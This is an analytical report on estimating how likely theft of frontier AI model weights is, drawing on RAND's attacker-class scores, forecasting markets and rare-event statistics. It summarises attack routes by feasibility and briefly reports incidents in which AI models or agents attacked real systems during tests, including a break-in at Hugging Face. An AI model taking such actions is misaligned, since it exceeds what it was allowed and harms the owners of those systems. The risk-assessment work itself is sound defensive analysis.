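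Even when the overall theft rate for other guarded goods can't be applied to AI, the rate for a single factor sometimes can. For example, records of spying by cleared staff give some idea of how often insiders try to steal secrets of any kind. It is harder to estimate the chance that a capable attacker who tries to copy a leading model's weights would succeed. Theft records for guarded goods don't help with that estimate, because materials such as uranium can't be stolen over a network.

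## Expert judgements of how easily weights could be stolen

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 study that introduced the five-step scales of attackers and security levels, is the most detailed expert assessment of how likely a capable attacker would be to steal a leading model's weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts and scored how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each of 38 methods.

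### Thirty-eight routes and five classes of attacker

RAND sorted the 38 routes into nine groups: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI (including distillation), unusual access to data or networks, physical access, the supply chain, and human intelligence (bribery, extortion and planted employees).

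RAND included most routes because it found that somebody had used them successfully against a real digital system. It included a few others because several experts attested to secret cases, or because most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely. RAND cited severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, American nuclear power plants, Google and Microsoft as evidence that heavy spending on security does not prevent them. Such cases show that an attack can work, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate because failed attempts rarely become public.

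RAND scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The scores divide the chance of success into five equal bands, from up to 20% for a 1 to more than 80% for a 5. The last two columns below count the routes at each end of the scale.

| Class of attacker | Comparable to | Budget | Routes above 60% | Routes at 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | one person, several days | $1,000 | 0 | 28 |
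| 2. Professional opportunists | one capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | 2 | 23 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced people, several months | $1 million | 13 | 9 |
| 4. Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, one year | $10 million | 18 | 1 |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | 29 | 0 |

The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold from class 2 to class 3 and again from class 4 to class 5, and another 11 routes pass the 60% mark at each of those steps. RAND put insiders in class 3 with crime syndicates because it judged that defending against either takes a similar investment, although an insider has far less money and skill.

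Individual routes vary a good deal.

| Route | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Known flaws in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Software flaws unknown to the maker, found one at a time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
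| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The counts in RAND's study don't always match its scores, so they are worth checking before citing. The number of routes open to states but not to other attackers is about a dozen in the introduction and eight in a later chapter. By the scores, there are nine, including a military takeover, which only class 5 attackers could attempt with more than a 20% chance of success.

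### How RAND obtained the scores

The 32 experts included six government national-security staff, six people from the security industry, two specialists in insider threats, 14 employees of frontier AI companies and four former employees of such companies. RAND first asked them to score routes themselves, then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where they could debate. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Each published score is a rounded "center of mass" of the answers, since some experts gave ranges or only comments.

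A typical score rests on far fewer than 32 opinions. People who see a tentative number also tend to stay close to it, which makes their agreement less informative. RAND threw out any claim that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that criminals cannot use a route they have already used. That is sensible, but it removes low scores more often than high ones, because it is much easier to prove that a route works than that it doesn't.

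The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking and about classes 1 to 3. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, and about what states can do. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers that worry governments most. RAND thought the scores were more likely to be too low than too high, partly because national-security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

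### What a score measures

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if further steps remained. A score of 5 for deceiving staff therefore means a better than 80% chance that the deception helps, not that the attacker steals the weights. If a theft takes three steps and each has a 70% chance once the previous one has worked, the whole theft has a 34% chance. But an attacker who fails on one route can try another. Combining the scores into a single probability would require knowing which routes a thief would need and which are alternatives.

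The experts also rated attacks on an easier target than a frontier developer should be. RAND told them to assume an average technology company with only commonplace protection, plus any particular defence that the route was meant to defeat. Each score describes whichever member of the attacker class is best at that route, so a score based on a resentful employee's access does not apply to a criminal gang in the same class.

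The scores are also more than two years old. RAND warned that seven routes, including deceiving staff and all five AI-specific ones, could change very quickly.

### Security levels and developers' claims

RAND defined each of its five security levels as the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number. As a starting rule, RAND assigns defences against an attack route to the lowest level whose attacker class scored above 1 on that route. Bribery scores 1 for class 2 and 4 for class 3, so defences against it start at level 3. Defences against planted employees start at level 4, so a developer that meets level 3 may have little protection against a foreign agent who applies for a job.

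People also define the levels differently. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027", uses a stricter test, under which a developer reaches a level only if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its weights in under two months. Dean judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, assuming that about 1,000 of their employees worked with model weights daily, and that Google might be at level 3.

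OpenAI's public assurances have been less specific. In October 2023 it said that it was investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, and that it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. OpenAI said whom it deliberately shared weights with, but not which classes of attacker it expected to stop. Any estimate of insider risk based on this statement should include the Microsoft staff who could access the weights. The statement also describes arrangements from three years ago.

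Anthropic has been more open, acknowledging the gaps in its security against state hackers and insiders described earlier. If the Financial Times was right that both companies are at level 3 or below, neither has the protection RAND considers necessary against even a routine state operation.

Outside critics had made much the same complaint. One talk, *Security*, argued that frontier laboratories would not be safe if a state made them a priority target, and that they were not on track to be able to deploy level 5. The speaker cited Linwei Ding's theft from Google, which did not involve weights. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, another talk, was equally pessimistic about current efforts but argued that the problem could be solved without new fundamental science. On that view, any estimate of a thief's chance of success could fall a long way if developers spent enough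 on security.

In a poll that Dean published, 17 of 27 people at an AI security workshop agreed that no company would reach level 5 unless the law required or strongly encouraged it and the US government helped. Five disagreed. Fifteen of the 27 also disagreed that a government effort with a dedicated budget of more than $100 billion could secure an entire frontier AI project to level 5 in under six months.

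### The chance that somebody tries

RAND's scores concern an attacker who has already decided to steal weights. A likelihood also needs the number of attempts:

expected thefts per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

The scores already account for attackers who give up on a route because it costs too much or is too risky, so an analyst who also lowers the number of attempts for that reason would count the same effect twice.

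There is very little evidence on how often states try to steal model weights. RAND estimated that the top states can run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, and cited a Washington Post report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Both figures cover every kind of target. If a state ran 100 operations a year and aimed one in 200 at a particular AI developer, that developer would face one attempt from that state every two years on average. The budgets in RAND's definitions may exaggerate what each attempt costs a state, because states reuse their tools.

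Motives give some idea of who would try to steal weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a thief could not usually make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. That should reduce attempts by criminals, except perhaps to steal models the public could not otherwise use. The background to *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, gives Russia a different motive. Russia can barely train models near the frontier because it depends on smuggled or Chinese chips, but it could use the chips it has to run copies of a stolen model.

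The numbers in the next table are invented to show how the two factors combine for one developer.

| Attacker | Attempts per year | Chance each succeeds | Expected thefts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 | 2 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Class 4 | 0.5 | 20% | 0.10 |
| Class 5 | 0.05 | 70% | 0.035 |
| Total | | | 0.175 |

The chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − exp(−0.175), or 16%. If class 5's attempts succeed 90% of the time, rather than the 70% the experts estimated, the chance rises only to 17%. But if the success rate stays at 70% and class 5 tries once every two years rather than once every 20, the chance rises to 39%. More interviews about feasibility would narrow the uncertainty about success rates, but how often class 5 tries depends on the priorities of a few governments, which can change faster than a developer can improve its defences.

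### Algorithmic insights

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI models. They listed 44 routes in nine groups and defined five matching levels of protection, drawing on a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Twenty experts took part, half of them in person.

Their scores look like the 2024 ones but mean something different. Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a route was feasible, and the study combined the answers into a five-point scale. A route that every expert thought barely feasible could therefore score higher than one that half of them thought certain to work and the rest thought infeasible. The 2024 scores were meant as probabilities, so analysts should not combine the two sets in one calculation.

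The experts rated human intelligence and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, but for weights RAND gave amateurs a 1 for bribery. The difference is plausible because the 2024 benchmark for level 2 keeps weights on servers and off employees' laptops, while a technique can be in anyone's notes or memory. Dean put the most important information from a month's research at about 10 kilobytes and counted the theft of 1 kilobyte of it as a breach. A thief after the weights would need to move about 2 terabytes a month. That is two billion times as much as 1 kilobyte, though Dean called the difference roughly a millionfold.

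A thief with enough chips and engineers might prefer to steal techniques rather than weights, because techniques carry over to later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Such a company might lose much of its advantage even if nobody tried to steal its weights, so a low rate of weight theft would not necessarily mean its technology was safe.

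They also found that experts' views differed by background. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth its cost, whereas most of those from the intelligence community thought it essential against states. A panel drawn mainly from one group would probably give different scores from one drawn mainly from the other.

### Published forecasts

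Some forecasts give a single probability that a theft will be both attempted and successful. Metaculus, where users submit probabilities, has asked about thefts in general in *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* and about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*. Manifold's Russian question asks about public attribution, and its *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* asks about public admission. The table also includes the poll at Dean's workshop.

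| What the question asks | Date of value | Who answered | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will weights of any frontier laboratory's AI system be stolen or leaked before 2030? | 28 December 2024 | 6 forecasters | 65% | Metaculus |
| Will a state "most likely" steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030? | 16 November 2024 | 27 workshop participants | 21 agreed, 4 neutral, 2 disagreed | Dean |
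| Will an authoritative source publicly blame a Russian actor for such a theft before 2030? | 16 December 2025 | 3 traders | 50% | Manifold |
| Will Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announce before 2027 that a cyberattack took weights? | 9 May 2026 | 36 traders | 41% | Manifold |
| Will anyone confirm before 2027 that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in took OpenAI's weights? | 9 September 2026 | 14 forecasters | 7% | Metaculus |

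In the workshop, 78% of participants thought a theft more likely than not, which is different from a 78% chance of theft. The result would have been the same if each of the 21 who agreed had put the chance at 55%. People who attend an AI security workshop are also more likely than most security professionals to think the threat is serious.

The first Metaculus question is the broadest because it covers leaks as well as thefts, and any system developed by a frontier laboratory. An old model that a careless customer posted online would presumably count. A 65% chance over five years implies about 0.21 incidents a year, assuming a constant rate. At that rate, there was a two-in-three chance of no incident between the start of 2025 and early December 2026, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence against the forecast. The chance of an incident in the remaining three years would still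 be nearly 50%.

Manifold's question about an announcement is much narrower, because it requires a cyberattack, one of four named companies and a public admission. Yet its 41% probability, with less than eight months to go, implies about 0.8 announcements a year, nearly four times the rate implied by the broader Metaculus question. Both could be right only if the risk had risen sharply between December 2024 and May 2026. The gap is more likely due to thin trading. Two apparently automated traders who bet against an announcement put the chance at 18% and about 25%, and even 18% implies a rate of 0.3 a year. One of these traders cited Dean's forecast as evidence that any theft would come in 2027, so the market price was not fully independent of that forecast.

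The 50% for Russia deserves no weight. With only three traders, it may be little more than the price at which the market opened.

#### The theft in "AI 2027"

Dean's forecast is the most detailed. In it, China steals the most advanced model of a fictional leading American company in early 2027, and the US government finds out within a month. The company then needs about 12 months of top-priority government support to get from security level 3 to level 5. Dean assumed that the weights would take up about 10 terabytes in April 2027, so stealing them in two months would mean moving 5 terabytes a month. Research on compressing weights is relevant because smaller files could be stolen faster.

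Dean did not give the theft a probability. It happens in a scenario that also assumes AI will automate most AI research during 2027, and a reader who doubts that assumption has less reason to expect the theft on that date. In January 2025 polls that Dean relied on, ten security specialists gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a 2027 theft within a month, and a 42% chance that a leading American cluster would reach level 5 before 2028. Dean raised these two estimates because capabilities and government involvement advance quickly in the scenario, and he included both events in it.

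The 47% is one of the few published expert estimates of the chance of detection. It is about whether the government would know, so the chance that the public would hear within a month must be lower.

The same ten people put the chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person at 51%, even if the project had selected its staff to avoid this. That implies about one such person per 280 researchers. Dean's assumption was one in 200 at the end of 2024, based on spies in the Manhattan Project. The illustrative rate used earlier for insider theft, one case per 50,000 person-years, would give one in 25,000 at any moment if a typical spy stayed in place for two years. The poll result is about 90 times as high, partly because it concerns a project that a rival state would badly want to infiltrate, and partly because the other rate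 was based on spies whom prosecutors caught.

#### Track record

Very few forecasts of this kind have resolved. In *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), Metaculus asked whether a leak or hack would make the weights of Meta's OPT-175B public by 2023. The median of 57 forecasters was 1%, and no leak occurred. This is weak evidence of skill, because even if the true chance had been 10%, there would have been no leak nine times in ten. LLaMA, a later Meta model, leaked about two months after the question closed.

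Manifold's question about an announcement will resolve "no" unless one of the four companies admits a theft in the last weeks of 2026. A "no" would count only slightly against the 41%, because an event with a 41% chance fails to happen 59% of the time.

Dean's forecast of security levels has held up fairly well so far. He expected the leading American company to be at about 3.3 on his version of the scale in December 2026. That month, the Financial Times reported a level of 3 or just below. Whether a theft has happened will be harder to check, because a year without news of one would not rule it out.

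## Turning few and unlike incidents into a probability

Published forecasts of weight theft imply about 0.2 to 0.8 incidents a year across the industry, while rates from nuclear sites and pathogen laboratories are much lower. Statistical methods for rare events can combine such evidence with a short incident record.

Suppose an analyst has followed five leading developers for four years, which is 20 developer-years of exposure, and there has been no publicly known theft of weights. Dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate of zero, which is not credible. The same problem arose in *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026), a study of sudden losses of supply on an electricity grid. Some wind farms had no failures in its four-year record, and a rate of zero would have removed them from the risk calculation regardless of their size.

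To estimate a usable probability, the analyst works out how high the rate could be, draws on outside knowledge, allows for thefts that nobody heard about, and gives older years less weight.

### How high the rate could be

The usual model for counting rare events is the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing n events:

P(n) = (rate × exposure)ⁿ × exp(−rate × exposure) / n!

For n = 0 this is exp(−rate × exposure), the chance of no theft in the warehouse example. As in that example, the model assumes a constant rate and independent thefts. It also assumes that thefts happen one at a time and that the count is complete.

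The model uses the developers' average theft rate, so it still works if some are more secure than others. But that average can be low even when one developer is very weak. If one of the five has its weights stolen 0.5 times a year and the others 0.02 times, the average is about 0.12, and there is still a 10% chance of no theft from any of them in four years.

The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have been a 5% surprise:

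exp(−20 × rate) = 0.05, so rate = 3.0 ÷ 20 = 0.15 a year

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. If none of n patients has a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the risk is 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. However, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, dates its first appearance in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown.

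At the upper bound of 0.15 thefts per developer per year, the five developers together would average 0.75 thefts a year. Four years without a known theft are therefore compatible with a 53% chance of at least one in the fifth.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on early drug trials, recommends a more general formula for researchers who want a confidence level other than 95%. For a Poisson rate, the upper bound is −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ exposure, or 0.08 at 80% confidence and 0.23 at 99%.

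If one theft had become known, the estimate would be 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05 a year, with a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.28. The chance of seeing at least one theft would be 2.5% at the lowest rate in that range, and the chance of seeing at most one would be 2.5% at the highest. The 0.15 bound puts the whole 5% at one end instead of splitting it, so the upper bound for no known thefts that is comparable with 0.28 is 3.7 ÷ 20, or 0.18.

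The bound also rises as the record gets shorter. If two developers are each watched for one year without a theft, the bound is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 thefts per developer-year, which is five times the upper end for the group that had a theft in 20 developer-years. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings* warns of the same paradox in medicine, where the rule can make a side effect that nobody has observed look more common than it is. Ranking developers by their upper bounds would therefore mostly rank them by the length of their records.

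### Adding outside knowledge

An analyst who knows something about theft rates before looking at the record can express it as a prior, a probability distribution for the rate. The most convenient prior for a Poisson rate is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. It works as if the analyst had already seen α events in β developer-years. After n more events in T developer-years, the average estimate of the rate is

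(α + n) ÷ (β + T)

The estimated rate is a weighted average of the prior rate and the observed rate, with a weight of T ÷ (β + T) on the observations. For the power grid, the prior has little effect on the estimate for a cable with 53 recorded failures but almost completely determines it for a wind farm with none.

The Jeffreys prior, with α = 0.5 and β = 0, is a common choice for analysts who have no outside knowledge. It gives the same results whether the analyst works in thefts per year or years per theft. *On Bayesian analysis of on-off measurements* (2016) shows that the gamma family also includes a uniform prior, with α = 1, and a scale-invariant prior, with α = 0, which works only after at least one event.

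| Prior | Events (α) | Developer-years (β) | Estimate with no theft | Estimate with one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| Metaculus forecast of December 2024 | 1 | 24 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Borrowed rate of 1 in 1,000, held loosely | 0.1 | 100 | 0.0008 | 0.009 |
| Borrowed rate of 1 in 1,000, held firmly | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

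With no known theft, the estimate is 0.025 a year under the Jeffreys prior and about 0.001 under the firmly held borrowed rate. Both estimates use the same record, so the 25-fold difference comes entirely from the prior. The firmly held rate counts as 1,000 years of observation, so the actual observations get only 2% of the weight.

The forecast row uses Metaculus's 65% chance of a theft or leak over five years. Assuming that the forecast covers five developers, this is a rate of one event in 24 developer-years. The row counts only the ten developer-years since the forecast, because the forecasters already knew that 2023 and 2024 had been quiet, and counting those years again would make the estimate too low.

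The average rate slightly overstates the chance of a theft, because it ignores uncertainty about the rate. The exact chance of at least one theft during a further exposure t is

P = 1 − ((β + T) ÷ (β + T + t))^(α + n)

For the five developers over the next year, t is 5. The chance is 10.6% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.5% under the firmly held borrowed rate.

#### How firmly to hold a borrowed rate

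Banks have the same difficulty with large frauds, which are too rare for any one bank to estimate from its own history. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) combines a bank's own count with outside information through the same gamma update. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) shows how to turn an expert's opinion into a prior. The expert gives a best estimate, such as 0.5 events a year, and a range, such as a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. The gamma distribution that fits these figures carries as much information as observing about 3.4 events in 6.8 years.

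In a simulation with a true rate of 0.6 events a year, this prior gave more accurate estimates than the raw count when there were few years of data, and bad years shifted those estimates less. But the prior was already close to the true rate. If the expert had estimated 0.05 with the same relative confidence, the prior would carry as much weight as 68 years of data with 3.4 events. After 15 years with nine events, the number expected at a rate of 0.6, the estimate would still be only 0.15.

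That is the danger of applying a rate from nuclear sites or pathogen laboratories to model weights, since neither has to guard against remote intruders who can copy what is stored there. An analyst can still use the borrowed rate but treat it as weaker evidence, as in the "held loosely" row. The estimate then starts at about the same level, but a single theft multiplies it by about 11.

Atwood (2014) reviewed ways of estimating failure rates for equipment that has never failed. One is to use a prior that fixes the average rate and otherwise assumes as little as possible. He found that data from similar equipment often give more accurate results than priors that use no outside information. He also suggests breaking a system into parts that do have failure data. An analyst of weight theft can do this by estimating attempts and success rates separately.

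#### Whether the choice of prior matters

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the prior matters when the count is zero. Semkow (2023) studied radiation detectors that register nothing and found no acceptable solution in classical statistics. Among the priors he compared, the maximum-entropy prior had the smallest bias. But according to *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, Astone and D'Agostini showed in 1999 that the upper bound hardly changes between reasonable priors, and that a uniform prior is a good practical choice.

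The running example fits both views. The uniform prior gives an upper bound of 0.15, the same as the rule of three, and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.10. The firmly held prior based on the borrowed rate gives 0.003. Astone and D'Agostini's result does not cover that prior, because it applies only to priors that allow for rates the observer had some hope of detecting. Someone sure that the rate is one in 1,000 would expect 0.02 thefts in 20 developer-years and would have had little reason to start counting.

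### Thefts that nobody hears about

If only half of thefts become public, 20 developer-years of observation provide as much evidence as 10 in which every theft became public. The 95% upper bound therefore rises from 0.15 to 3 ÷ 10, or 0.30 a year.

| Share of thefts that become public | Effective developer-years | Upper bound | Estimate with Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
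| 50% | 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 24% | 4.8 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The 24% figure is the earlier illustration for weight theft. At 10%, the record is almost useless, because the bound still allows more than one theft per developer per year.

*Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of residents report that they have not been burgled. Burglary there is probably rare, but the same report from only 10% of residents would be much weaker evidence of that. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that doctors who read "no serious side effects" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long.

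The share of thefts that becomes public depends on the thief. For people who post weights online it is close to 100%, so the bound stays near 0.15. For an intelligence service it could be 10% or less. Applying a single detection rate to both would understate how strong the record is as evidence about people who post weights and overstate how strong it is for intelligence services.

Delays in detecting or disclosing incidents also matter. US Rep. Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of a series of incidents in which its models attacked real systems during tests had gone undetected for about three months. If weight thefts took a year to become public, the latest year would contribute nothing, and the exposure would fall from 20 developer-years to 15. If only half of thefts became public, it would fall further to 7.5, which gives a bound of 0.40.

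Those incidents were not thefts of weights, but they suggest that discoveries can come in bunches, because one company's announcement prompts others to search. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A long quiet period followed by several announcements would therefore not prove that thefts had become more common.

Borrowed rates need the same correction. If half of pathogen thefts also went unnoticed, a known rate of one per 1,000 site-years would mean a true rate of one per 500. Correcting the developers' record but not the borrowed rate would make the final estimate too low.

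### Older years count for less

Chinese prices for restricted servers rose about fivefold in a year, developers have changed their security, and attackers have better tools than in 2023. A simple way to allow for change is to multiply the weight of each year by 0.7 for every year of age. The four years then count as

1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 = 2.53 years

For five developers, this is 12.7 developer-years instead of 20, and the upper bound rises to 0.24. If we also assume that only half of thefts become public, the effective exposure falls to 6.3 developer-years and the bound rises to 0.47.

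The 0.7 discount is a judgement, and it halves the weight of evidence about every two years. An analyst who thinks the threat changes faster might use 0.5, which gives 9.4 developer-years and a bound of 0.32 before any allowance for undetected thefts. Known thefts need the same discount as the years they happened in. With the 0.7 discount and a Jeffreys prior, one theft three years ago gives an estimate of 0.07 a year, while one theft this year gives 0.12.

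Discounting only makes the analyst less certain. It doesn't adjust the estimate upward for more frequent attacks or downward for better defences. An analyst who believes that attempts have doubled should multiply the estimated rate by two and state that factor separately, so that a reader who disagrees can remove it.

Gradually discounting older data works poorly when conditions change suddenly. If a developer moves its model weights to a far more secure system, this method relies too much on the years before the move. The same applies to counts of diversion before and after the export rules of November 2026.

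### Errors from unlike samples

Most of the errors below make theft look more common than it is. The table shows the size of each error, using the running example where it fits.

| Error | Wrong figure | Better figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling three leaks with break-ins at the five developers | 0.15 a year | 0.025 a year | too high |
| Counting one theft twice | 0.10 a year (interval 0.012 to 0.36) | 0.05 a year (0.001 to 0.28) | too high and too certain |
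| Counting people who could not have copied the weights | 1 theft per 48,000 person-years | 1 per 1,800 | too low |
| Choosing the period after a cluster | 2.25 leaks a year | 0.5 to 0.7 | too high |
| Treating linked thefts as independent | 22% chance of a theft next year | 5% | too high for one theft, too low for several |
| Averaging losses when the sample contains no huge theft | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | too low |
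| Averaging losses when the sample happens to contain one | $3.0 million | $1.5 million | too high |

#### Pooling and double counting

The three known leaks came from Anlatan, Meta and Mistral, none of which is among the five developers in the example. Counting their leaks but not their years of exposure therefore inflates the rate. Counting both would still overstate the rate for a developer that gives nobody a copy of its model, because two of the leaks came from people who had permission to hold one. It would understate the rate for a company that installs its model on customers' machines, because most of the pooled exposure comes from developers that don't.

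Incident databases make it easy to pool unlike events. An analyst who counted every entry that mentions security would count reports about risk as losses. For example, the entry *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (OECD, 2026) records only the publication of a risk report. OECD's monitor labelled it a hazard rather than an incident, with an AI-generated explanation that no harm had occurred.

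A theft is most likely to be counted twice when sources describe it differently, as with the Reno trailer and the rammed escorts. If it is the only theft in the data, counting it twice doubles the estimate and raises the lower end of the interval almost tenfold, so a single badly documented case can look like proof that thefts happen regularly.

#### The wrong exposure

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, used Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026 on human-feedback platforms where safeguards against help with biological weapons were not running.

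Those 50,000 contractors count toward the exposure for misuse of a model but not for theft of its weights, because talking to a model doesn't give anyone a copy of them. Suppose 2,000 employees could copy the weights and one did so during those 11 months. The rate would be about one theft per 1,800 person-years. Including the contractors in the exposure would make the theft rate among insiders look 26 times lower.

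#### Choosing the period after a cluster

People tend to commission estimates after a run of thefts. The three leaks happened within 16 months, a rate of 2.25 a year, but the rate is only 0.72 a year over the 50 months from the first leak to December 2026. Even this is slightly high because the period starts with a leak, and leaving that leak out gives 0.48.

Clusters of leaks can happen by chance. If leaks occurred at random at a constant average rate of one a year, there would be a 57% chance that at least one calendar year in a ten-year period had three or more. An analyst who used only that year's data would estimate the rate at three or more times its true value. Starting the period just after the cluster would make the rate look too low. The analyst can avoid both errors by choosing the period for a reason unrelated to thefts, such as starting it when the first developer began to keep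 its weights private.

#### Linked thefts

Thefts may be linked because developers use the same software and suppliers. Suppose that once in 20 years a flaw in a shared product lets a thief steal models from all five developers. The long-run average is five thefts in 100 developer-years, or 0.05 per developer per year. Treating the thefts as independent gives a 22% chance of at least one next year, but the true chance is 5%. It also makes the loss of all five models in one year look practically impossible, although every theft in this example happens that way. This would mislead a government worried about several models leaking at once.

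#### Averages dominated by huge losses

Suppose one cargo theft in 200 costs $100 million and the rest cost $1 million each. The true average is about $1.5 million. A sample of 50 thefts has a 78% chance of containing no $100 million theft, in which case its average is $1 million. If it contains one, its average is about $3 million. Most samples this small therefore understate the risk, and the rest overstate it badly.

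Four of the AI freight loads listed for 2026 were worth $10 million or more, for a total of about $72 million. The 95% interval for a count of four runs from about one to ten, so at the same average value of $18 million, the expected loss from such loads could be anywhere from $20 million to $185 million a year. That range is too narrow, because the next large load might be worth far more than the average. Giving separate rates for large and ordinary thefts is safer than multiplying the total number of thefts by one average value.

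### Whether to give a number at all

Some security experts think that probabilities like these do more harm than good. In *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), a National Research Council committee advising on the protection of US nuclear weapons sites concluded that more precise numbers would not help officials balance cost against security. The main reason was that there is no sound basis for listing everything a creative attacker might try, or for assigning probabilities to those attacks. The committee still saw value in structured thinking about risk, and recommended that the sites consider a plausible range of attackers' aims, capabilities and tactics, and look at those aims from the attacker's side.

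Myers (2012), in a dissertation on nuclear terrorism, took the other side and developed a quantitative method for governments. He reasoned that they need a way to compare the many security measures they could spend their limited money on.

The committee's objection is strongest for thefts by states, because four years without an incident are little evidence of what an intelligence service will decide next. It is much weaker for freight theft, where different gangs make hundreds of attempts a year and an insurer has to set a price anyway.

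A risk estimate given in words instead of numbers is still a judgement. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers cannot tell from these words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold, and no later record could prove either rating wrong. If a developer rated the risk of weight theft this way, an insurer could not use the rating.

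A useful compromise is to ask how high the rate would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a security upgrade costs $20 million a year and halves the rate of theft. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the upgrade pays for itself when the rate is above

$20 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion) = 0.04 a year

The estimates above fall on both sides of that threshold, so the decision depends on the choice of prior and on the share of thefts that become public. If a theft would cost $20 billion, including harm to others, the threshold falls to 0.002. With no known theft, only the estimates based on the rate borrowed from laboratories and nuclear sites fall below that, whether the analyst treats the rate as a weak or a strong prior. Both costs are invented, but the same calculation works with real costs and needs only a rough estimate of the rate.

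### A form for reporting an estimate

The form below is filled in for a truck carrying ten eight-chip servers and for the weights of one developer's best model.

| Item | One hardware shipment | One set of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Event | a thief takes the whole load, by any method | somebody copies the weights without the developer's consent, whether or not it becomes public |
| Population | a $5.5 million load from the San Francisco Bay Area to Texas | the best private model of one of five leading developers |
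| Period | one journey in December 2026 | the next 12 months |
| Thieves included | all, including drivers and warehouse staff | all, including states and employees |
| Known incidents | 111 thefts worth about $150 million in a year | none in 20 developer-years |
| Outside evidence | none | Metaculus forecast, treated as one event in 24 developer-years |
| Share that becomes known | all in the main estimate, half at the top of the range | half |
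| Discount for age | none | 0.7 for each year |
| Other adjustments | three journeys per server, route three times as risky as average | none |
| Estimate | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 | 6% |
| Range | 0.003% to 0.9% | 0.2% to 38% |
| Most doubtful assumption | the extra risk of the route | the share that becomes known |
| Effect of one more incident | a $38 million theft would raise the estimate by about a quarter | one public theft would roughly double it |

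The shipment estimate starts with the earlier figure of 0.017% of value per journey. The guess that this route is three times as risky raises it to 0.05%, for an expected loss of about $2,750. The low end of the range spreads the lowest freight rate, 0.01%, over three journeys and adds no extra risk for the route. The high end is 0.3%, assuming all of it falls on this journey.

Counting error adds little to the uncertainty in the shipment estimate. The 95% interval for a count of 111 is about 91 to 134, or about 20% either way, while the range in the table is about 300-fold. Nearly all of that range comes from definitions and guesses, so another year of the same data would not narrow it much.

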